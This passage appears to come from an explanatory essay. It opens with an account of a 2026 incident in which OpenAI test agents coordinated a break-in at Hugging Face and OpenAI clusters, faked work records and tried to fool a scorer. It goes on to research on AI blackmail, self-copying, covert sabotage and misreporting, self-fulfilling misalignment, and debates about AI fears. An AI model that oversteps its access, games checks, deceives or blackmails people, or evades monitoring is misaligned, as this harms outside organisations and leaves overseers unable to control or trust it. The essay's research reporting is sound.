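| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face logins that somebody had left exposed online. |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds of agents join a break-in at Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
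| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and an alert starts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents attacked Hugging Face, and tells the company. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the agents' behaviour with the help of a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public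 can use.

### What the agents were after

The agents write out their reasoning as they work, and METR could read it, so what they "believed" is known, at least in the sense of what they wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that produced the right flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not found the flag through the intended flaw.

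OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have handed in the flags and received full marks. Instead they spent days on ways to fool a check that didn't exist. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that they did this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Many of the agents could not have solved their tasks honestly. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken through the intended flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

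METR and OpenAI disagree somewhat about why the agents broke in. OpenAI (2026) first said that they went to Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, and in August it still listed looking up solutions online as a main reason. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's account better explains why agents that already had the right flag carried on, and OpenAI's August account also describes many such cases.

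METR's evidence has limits. Its team had six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their text, although METR states that it disclosed any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The team couldn't run the main model. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, often millions of words or word fragments long, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. METR noticed that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly secure, since a simple text search for use of the message board found 1,196, but the account of motives depends much more on the AI readers.

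### The name

Laurie Kellman and Lindsey Bahr of the Associated Press reported that people were calling 22 July "Skynet Day". A Malaysian newspaper ran their article as *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (The Star, 2026). In the film, Skynet's date is the day it attacks. The real "Skynet Day" marks the public's alarm rather than anything the agents did, since it came nine days after Hugging Face had shut them out and one day after OpenAI's announcement.

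Kellman and Bahr use the Skynet comparison but write that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". They also quote James Cameron, who wrote the screenplay, as saying that "the Skynet problem" is "an actual thing", though he said this in 2024, before the break-in. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for dangers in AI models, is quoted telling his colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident".

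OpenAI preferred the phrase "warning shot". So did Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writing for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence). She added that the attack "might be the last one we get". A warning shot does little damage but suggests that something worse may follow. The events of July can support that suggestion only if future systems resemble the agents in the test.

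Two roboticists at Sheffield Hallam University, Alessandro Di Nuovo and Samuele Vinanzi, rejected the comparison in an article for The Conversation, which the Romanian news site Digi24 reported on. They think it is tempting but wrong to assume that incidents like these lead directly to a system that escapes, decides humanity is an obstacle and acts against it. They think such a system would lack physical access to what it needed.

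### Many agents and an assigned goal

METR found a crowd of agents with several organisers, whereas the Associated Press article describes the escape of "an advanced AI model", which sounds like a single runaway machine. One organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. But it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, and it seems to have turned to other things after a search there found nothing useful. The agents also quarrelled, and one complained that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause.

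Most of the agents were copies of one model, which may have made cooperation easier. METR often saw agents immediately understand messages that looked too short to make sense, perhaps because the sender and reader were nearly identical systems with similar tasks. Drexler had instead recommended using a variety of systems that can't negotiate with one another. OpenAI had also trained the main model to work in teams, and the company thinks the unauthorised messages resulted from that training.

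OpenAI had given the agents their goal, which was to pass the test. It had also told them to use only the intended flaw, but they ignored that instruction. A few stopped working on their own tasks and collected logins and access that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gather resources in this way.

It also predicts that agents will try to stay in operation, but some of these agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure. One recruiter argued that the volunteer had already spoiled its own chances by seeing the flag, while the experiment could save hundreds. An agent in that position loses little by stopping, so its behaviour is compatible with the argument about the paperclip machine and its off switch, though very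 different from Skynet's fight for survival.

Goals also passed from one agent to another. An agent that was about to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face wrote that it should not harm real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission to continue. Checking each agent's goal before the test might not have revealed the danger, because some of the bad instructions came from other agents during the test.

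### No hostility, and no innocence either

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. Nothing in METR's findings suggests hatred of people or a wish to rule them. Agents researched ways to falsify the records of their work, and at least 96 records contain faked results, all of them small and obvious trials. When the agents explained why they wanted to do this, they wrote about fooling the automatic scorer. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

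The records that METR read in August show agents recognising that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and then joining it. *Fortune* therefore went too far in July when it told readers that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. The case resembles the Future of Life Institute's example of dam builders who flood an ants' nest, except that the agents often noted that they were doing wrong.

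AI agents acted on both sides of the break-in, so it was not a fight between people and machines. Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", and others took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person. Hugging Face used AI agents to detect the break-in and open-source models to reconstruct it. People at both companies wanted the attack to end, but for several days OpenAI didn't know that its own test had caused it.

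The same models produced both these refusals and the attack, so one copy's good behaviour is weak evidence of how another copy will behave, especially once other agents start giving it instructions.

### Fast, but not sudden

On the morning of 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the message board were working on the attack on Hugging Face, and by the afternoon nearly all of them were. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single process on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

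Hugging Face stopped the agents within about two days, which is fast compared with most stories of runaway machines, but the episode began earlier and ended later. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. After 13 July, agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems for another six days, and they might have continued longer if an alert had not led investigators to them.

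OpenAI says that its current monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI wasn't running the software on these tests. The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after improving the monitor with knowledge of this incident. OpenAI also found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. METR had no mandate to check OpenAI's safeguards.

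Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents, which fits the wording of the EU code. But it could shut them down once it knew about them, so the event does not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the event looks like a deviation, since nobody has reported severe damage. The rebuilding of a whole research cluster and the delays to OpenAI's training bring it somewhat closer to the next level.

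### What the agents still needed

The agents depended on OpenAI for nearly everything, including the computing power that ran them. The message board grew partly because OpenAI's researchers started new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and some of those agents found the board and joined in.

At about half past one in the morning of 12 July, Universal Time, a large share of the agents stopped at once. METR doesn't know why but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that morning, and activity dropped sharply. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so the shutdown is very unlikely to have been a response to it. Unlike Skynet, which kept running when its operators tried to shut it down, many of these agents seem to have been shut down by chance.

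Agents ran commands on other companies' computers, and by 19 July they had taken over the cluster that runs the virtual machines in which OpenAI's agents work. Such access lets an agent act on more computers, but to become independent of its developer, it would have to copy its model's *weights* (the billions of numbers that training produces) to other computers powerful enough to run them.

RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself: obtaining money and computing power, getting its weights away from the developer, starting a working copy elsewhere and keeping that copy running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions.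 Models could rent servers and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long.

In December 2025 AISI reported that two newer models succeeded more than 60% of the time on its self-copying tests. It still thought a real attempt was unlikely to work, and it had seen no model try one unprompted. The tests are simplified, and a system has to get through every step. If each of the four steps had an independent 60% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about 13% of the time. At 90% per step, that would rise to about 66%, so the dependence on people could weaken quickly. The models of July 2026 are more capable than the ones in these studies, and in practice they found logins, ran code on strangers' machines and kept their access for days.

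### Hands, laboratories and power stations

A copy on a rented server would still need people to produce electricity and replace broken parts. Di Nuovo and Vinanzi apply the same argument to the best-known disaster scenarios. A language model can't make a dangerous virus without trained people to handle materials in a laboratory. Nuclear power stations usually keep their safety systems off the internet and have backups that don't use digital networks. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, probably had to be carried in on an infected USB stick. They argue that even an AI with robots is unlikely to do grave harm without human help, and that if a person does help, that person is the malicious actor.

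An article in Scientific American reaches a similar view of human extinction. In one of its scenarios, an AI secretly arranges the production of a few hundred million tonnes of very strong greenhouse gases, which would make the Earth too hot for people. The gases would weigh less than the plastic the world makes each year, but making them would still take an enormous chemical industry. None of the article's scenarios could happen by accident.

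These arguments are strong against stories in which a machine acts alone and soon, but weaker against gradual accounts, in which people build the robots and automate the factories themselves. They also don't cover harm that needs no laboratory, such as the harm the agents did in July entirely through computers.

The main reply is that a machine can act in the physical world by getting people to act for it. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, researchers at the organisation that became METR had the model message a worker on an odd-job website for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had suggested the website and operated the browser, so the test is better evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person than that it could act independently.

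AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a more serious attempt with far less help. AISI gave several models a hacking challenge 122 times, with internet access and without the usual filters. In ten of the runs, it found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. When it needed a person's approval, it researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them, who refused.

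AISI found no resulting harm. It had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. AISI can't say how far the agents understood that the people were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but the behaviour also occurred when the agent had what it needed. AISI had never told an agent to deceive anyone, and it thinks the deception came from persistence with the task.

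The maintainer's refusal supports Di Nuovo and Vinanzi, because a person stood in the way and did the job. But a machine can ask many people. Suppose each person it approaches helps with probability *p*, reports it with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. If the machine stops as soon as somebody helps, its chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is

*p* / (*p* + *r*).

If 1% of people would help and 9% would report the request, the chance of finding a helper before being reported is 10%, however many people there are to ask. If the figures are reversed, the chance is 90%, and a plan that needs five helpers would find them all about 59% of the time. Suspicion therefore protects people more than a shortage of willing helpers does, as long as somebody acts on the reports.

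Di Nuovo and Vinanzi's own evidence gives some reason to doubt that people will be suspicious enough. They fear that people will stop thinking for themselves, and they cite a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestions were correct, but the least experienced were right less than 20% of the time when the suggestions were wrong. They trusted the machine without meaning to harm their patients. Similarly, a laboratory technician who fills an ordinary-looking order may not notice anything to report. Many companies that make DNA to order already check both the sequence and the customer, and those checks could stop a machine's order just as they could stop a terrorist's.

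## AI models trained on stories about evil AI

Language models learn from huge collections of human writing, which include many stories about AI turning on people. Some researchers suspect that such stories make the models more likely to misbehave. If they are right, a story like *The Terminator* could make AI less safe even if its plot is impossible.

### How a story could affect a model

A model in pretraining has to learn what computers tend to do in stories where their owners want to switch them off, because it has to predict the next line of such stories. In later stages, called *post-training*, developers train the model to behave as an assistant and follow rules. They can't cover every situation, and in situations they haven't covered, the model may do what an AI usually does in the texts it was trained on.

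Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a harmless example of how descriptions of an AI in training data can shape a model's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Alexander Turner, who had earlier proved a theorem about agents that keep their options open, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that models may behave badly partly because their training text describes AI behaving badly. This hypothesis is called *self-fulfilling misalignment*. His concern extends to nonfiction, such as a blog post arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals.

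Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that much of the misbehaviour researchers find in AI models closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been good, researchers may look only for what they expect, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour.

In one of the clearest cases, Anthropic found while training its Claude 4 models that a model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, rather than from fiction. Transcripts from that research had probably ended up in the training data, and Anthropic had to do more training to remove the deception.

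### Blackmail at an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional scenarios. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known one. A model working inside a company learns from the company's emails that it is about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

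Anthropic calls this *agentic misalignment*, meaning that a model working as an agent pursues some aim against its users' wishes. The researchers deliberately left the models little choice except to fail or do harm, and they described the lethal scenario as "extremely contrived". At a real company, a model could usually do something else, such as ask a manager to reconsider, so the percentages don't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary work. The test also reads like a thriller, with an affair revealed just when the model can use it, which matters if models tend to continue stories.

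### Small models with different reading

The blackmail tests can't show where the behaviour came from, because nobody varied the models' training data. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained their own models from scratch so they could change the text about AI while keeping nearly everything else the same.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights, or parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text. The researchers filtered out most writing about AI for another, replacing about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a difficult choice. The systems choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents include news articles,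 research papers, science fiction and film summaries.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each offering one good and one bad action. In a question inspired by *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about runaway AI, the model has to design its successor. It can build one that follows the developers' specification or one that secretly shares the model's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to new situations.

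| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, main set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's results are direct evidence for Turner's hypothesis, since it was trained on less text about AI and made fewer bad choices on both sets. But the filter removed factual writing as well as fiction, including much that was neutral or favourable to AI, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from novels and films.

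Adding text about good AI had a large effect, which carried over to the second set. Adding text about bad AI had a much weaker effect, and none on the second set. A model that guessed would make the bad choice half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. The model trained on extra text about bad AI looks more like a model with no settled tendency than one inclined to make the bad choice.

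Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, while the one trained on the good-AI documents did so 9% of the time. The model trained on the bad-AI documents did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what a simple version of the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

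When the researchers didn't add the bad-AI text until just before post-training, some of the harm lasted. An earlier write-up of *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that further training on harmless material partly undid the post-training, moving the models back towards the rates they had before it.

These models were small, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. They also left out the reasoning training that large developers now use. The tests were multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer to those might still behave differently when given an email account and a job to finish.

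### What Anthropic found out about Claude

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. They considered three hypotheses:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from other parts of its training, such as those that teach skills.
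- The safety training had a gap, and Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Anthropic's researchers now think a gap in Claude's safety training was largely responsible for its misbehaviour in the blackmail test. The training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in the test the model acts on its own and uses tools such as email. When Anthropic added descriptions of tools to the safety exercises, misbehaviour fell faster, even though the exercises never required the tools. The researchers would also have expected further training to bring the misbehaviour back if such training had been the cause, but it didn't.

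In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It did this fairly often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude, and much more often when the AI had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model playing some other AI relies less on its safety training and more on its general idea of how AIs behave.

To change that general idea, they generated stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. Many showed a character staying calm in difficult conversations and described its thoughts. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on such stories and a large set of documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the characters' calm matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work.

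These experiments give good evidence of a gap in the safety training, and they show that adding documents and stories improved the model's behaviour. They don't show that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. According to Leistner (2026), Anthropic wrote on X, in a statement beginning "We believe", that the "original source" was internet text that portrays AI as evil. Internet text includes research papers and forum posts as well as stories, but the article's headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, mentions only stories and leaves out "We believe".

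A remedy can work without reversing the cause of a problem, and one that used no stories worked at least as well. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and gets thoughtful advice. A fairly small set of these conversations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to almost zero. Examples of an AI simply behaving well in situations like the tests reduced it only to 15%, so explaining the reasons seems to matter.

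A proper test of the science-fiction explanation would require training a model like Claude without the fiction while keeping everything else the same. A rival explanation, instrumental convergence, fits what some of the models wrote. One reasoned that it had to prevent its shutdown because it could not serve its assigned goal afterwards.

### An actor or an agent?

If Turner's hypothesis is right, the blackmailing model is playing a role like Skynet's and need not have any lasting goal of surviving. The effect of changing the AI's name supports this view, because a model with one fixed goal should pursue it under any name. The hostility between people and machines would then come partly from human writers. The engineer is blackmailed either way, though, and an agent can do a lot of damage before it stops playing the role.

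*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that a model can also learn harmful behaviour from short stories that have only human characters. In some of the stories, a helpful person gives good advice until somebody insults them, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which only 100 contained this sabotage. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. When none of the training stories contained sabotage, the model gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

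Models can pick up things that no character says aloud. In another set of stories, a character gives good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggests that they dislike the work. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

In the experiments, a model also took on more from characters who resemble it, such as helpful people, than from dismissive ones. This suggests that HAL 9000, which politely looks after its crew at first, might influence a model more than Skynet does, although the researchers didn't test famous fictional machines. Claude's idea of how to react to being replaced could also have come from human characters, since many novels have employees who know the boss's secrets. However, the researchers added their stories after the rest of the training, and a story in the middle of pretraining probably has less influence.

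### Failures with less of a film plot

Claude Opus 4.5 no longer misbehaved in Anthropic's original scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for other failures in 14 newer models from six companies. In the simulations, agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

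In the fraud case, the founder of a failing company asks GPT-5.5 to send investors a final figure, although the company's lawyer has told him to wait for her approval. GPT-5.5 has access to her instruction but sends the figure anyway. The founder then asks it to clean up a spreadsheet that lists a $35,000 transfer to himself, and it removes that line. It refuses only when he asks it to rewrite the board's minutes so that the payment looks approved. Unlike HAL and Skynet, which disobey the people in charge of them, this agent obeys too readily, so training that rewards helpfulness seems a more likely cause than fiction.

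The sabotage case is closer to a film plot. In this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro works in an AI laboratory and has objected to an experiment that would weaken a model's ability to report on itself. In one run it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the procedure had no effect, and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the project leader asked precise questions. The model interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Of the 11 other models tested, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once, though most of the others sometimes interfered openly.

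Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and adjusted their scenarios to some of the models, so their results can't show which kinds of failure are most common, or that fictional villains no longer influence models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. If models do play roles, a model that recognises a safety test may also recognise the role it is usually expected to play in one.

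### How easily does later training override the reading?

Critics have accused AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, of helping to cause the misalignment it warns about. The group's reply, *Against misalignment as self-fulfilling*, argues that post-training shapes a model far more than pretraining does. For example, Claude seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, which is rare among fictional robots. The group also expects training on hard problems to make up a growing share of all training, and argues that this can make models ruthless without any influence from stories. It discusses an experiment in which documents describing Claude as a cheat made Claude cheat more, but ordinary post-training removed most of the effect.

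Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a model's good behaviour can be just as fragile. Before post-training, they trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about an invented world where AI dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules when assigning crews to trading voyages. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the fair one reduced this to 13%, although in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

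Other results conflict on whether the effects of such documents last through further training. Baines and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which the effects tended to disappear during training in reasoning, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their documents lasted. One possible reason is that Anthropic's further training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not counteract the documents, whereas the 164 examples in the trading world did.

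If so, developers should also be able to easily override the influence of stories about evil AI wherever they train against it. The influence would remain mainly in situations that post-training doesn't cover, which is where Kutasov and colleagues found the problem with Claude.

### Filter the stories, add better ones, or leave them alone?

Filtering the training data is the most obvious response, but in experiments by Tice and colleagues it worked much less well than adding examples of good AI behaviour. The filtered data contained almost nothing about AI in dangerous situations, while the added documents often describe an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it. A model with no information about misaligned AI would also be of little use to researchers trying to detect it or legislators trying to regulate it. And if models also learn from human characters, filtering out stories about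 evil AI would leave in most fictional examples of blackmail.

The case for filtering a narrower kind of text is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research wants developers to filter out descriptions of the security measures they use against their own models. A misbehaving model would then have to work out for itself how to get around those measures, and might make mistakes that people could notice. Developers could also keep the stories but label them as good or bad, and train the model not to imitate the bad ones.

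In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding text about benevolent AI to the training data lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by only two to four percentage points. The text worked nearly as well when they added it only in the last 1% of the training before post-training, so a developer could try this on an existing model. One organisation has received a $5,000 grant to explore publishing fiction about benevolent AI for models to train on.

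Developers evidently can't foresee every situation, since Claude 4's safety training covered almost nothing an agent does with tools. Adding good text therefore seems better than leaving the stories alone and relying on post-training, but the trading experiment shows that a little contradictory training can undo its effect. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

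### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

It takes a lot of text about bad AI to affect a model, so it is a poor plan for people who worry about AI to keep quiet about it, as some critics conclude they should. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of bad-AI documents in pretraining, roughly as much text as 40,000 novels, and the effect was still modest. As AI Futures Project argues, one more story makes almost no difference to a model but may make a real difference to how people think about AI.

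Text about a specific model may be an exception, because a later version can associate the text with itself, as Claude seems to have done with Anthropic's transcripts. But the model's developer can publish its research and still keep it out of its own training data.

A reader asked Turner to make clear that he wasn't telling people to stop discussing the danger. Turner at first thought this too defensive, but later added a note advising people to intervene on AI training, "not on human conversations". Another reader argued that silence gains nothing if stories about bad AI do no harm. If human writing in general can misalign a model, the reader said, somebody has to tell developers. Silence would help only if all other writing were safe to train on and nobody had yet written about a murderous computer, but *2001: A Space Odyssey* already featured one in 1968.

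## What the stories do to public opinion and to research

Critics say that stories about runaway machines distract the public and politicians from harm that AI already does, for example when hiring software rejects applicants unfairly. They also say that scholars have adopted the stories' assumptions without examining them.

### British opinion before ChatGPT

In a 2018 report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the Royal Society warned that English-language stories focus on humanlike machines and tend towards extreme hopes or fears. It thought this could lead people to debate the wrong problems.

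The following year Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a survey of a representative sample of just over 1,000 people in the United Kingdom. They presented eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. People were more excited than worried about only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would help people live longer. When the researchers asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI developed, and some attributed this to the power of companies or the government.

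The people who answered "robots" may have got the idea from films, though the survey can't show where anyone's ideas came from. The best-known of the eight ideas were about automation, and fewer people knew the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. So the public was still thinking about jobs, despite *The Terminator*. These figures are now out of date, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and gave people something other than a robot to picture.

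### The distraction argument

The complaint about distraction became prominent in 2023, when well-known researchers and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction. *Nature*'s editors wrote, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this passage. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

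Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had similar worries. One said that thought experiments about very capable AI are vivid and so make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. This expert was thinking of serious books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, not of Hollywood.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the complaint out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

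- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write bills about AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true.

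Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the warnings. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Academics, politicians and philanthropists joined executives in signing the best-known warning, a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety.

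The first reply is stronger than the second. A list of signatures shows who agreed with the warning, but not whom ministers listen to afterwards. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI training, so he has a stake in the answer.

California is a small test of the claim about politicians. Its Senate Bill 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, dealt with catastrophic harm from models more advanced than any that existed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In the month before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including several on fake images and videos. The legislature evidently had time for present harms despite the long public fight over SB 1047, although nobody knows what it would have passed without that fight.

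Distraction can mean that present harms get a smaller share of attention or that they get less attention in total. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, all about present harms. After a frightening report it holds 16, with 11 on present harms and five on loss of control. The share for present harms has fallen from 100% to 69%, but they get one more hearing than before. If the committee only has time for ten hearings, the same five on loss of control leave five for everything else. Whether alarm distracts from present harms therefore depends partly on whether it leads the committee to hold more hearings.

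Even where time is short, the distraction argument doesn't show that present harms should get all of it. *Big bang, low bar* relies on the basic risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of eight million. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to estimate the probability. If the true chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight, and no one has a good way to tell these two cases apart.

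### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities. Each participant saw one of three kinds of news headlines, which presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result later.

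People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk. The catastrophic headlines made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich statement that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Hoes summarised the result online by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, objects to the phrase but notes that a researcher who uses it is unlikely to have been hoping to clear warnings about existential risk of distracting people from current harms.

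The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that fear of one thing pushes out fear of another. They are weaker evidence about films, because a headline takes only a few seconds to read and most of the participants had presumably grown up with *The Terminator* or stories like it. There was no comparison group of people who hadn't been exposed to such stories. Still, if decades of these stories had greatly reduced people's concern about ordinary harms, it would be surprising to find that concern so high.

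The experiments also measured what individuals say, whereas much of the distraction argument is about institutions. A reader can easily worry about two risks at once, but a regulator with 20 inspectors has to divide them between the two. Hoes and Gilardi's result therefore doesn't show whether catastrophic warnings change budgets, laws or newspaper coverage.

Their study came out 15 months before the break-in at Hugging Face. A headline about the break-in would describe harm that AI agents have already done, and it would also remind many readers of Skynet. It would fit two of the experiment's categories, so a new version of the experiment would have to separate how severe a danger is from how soon it might arrive.

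### What 81 papers assume

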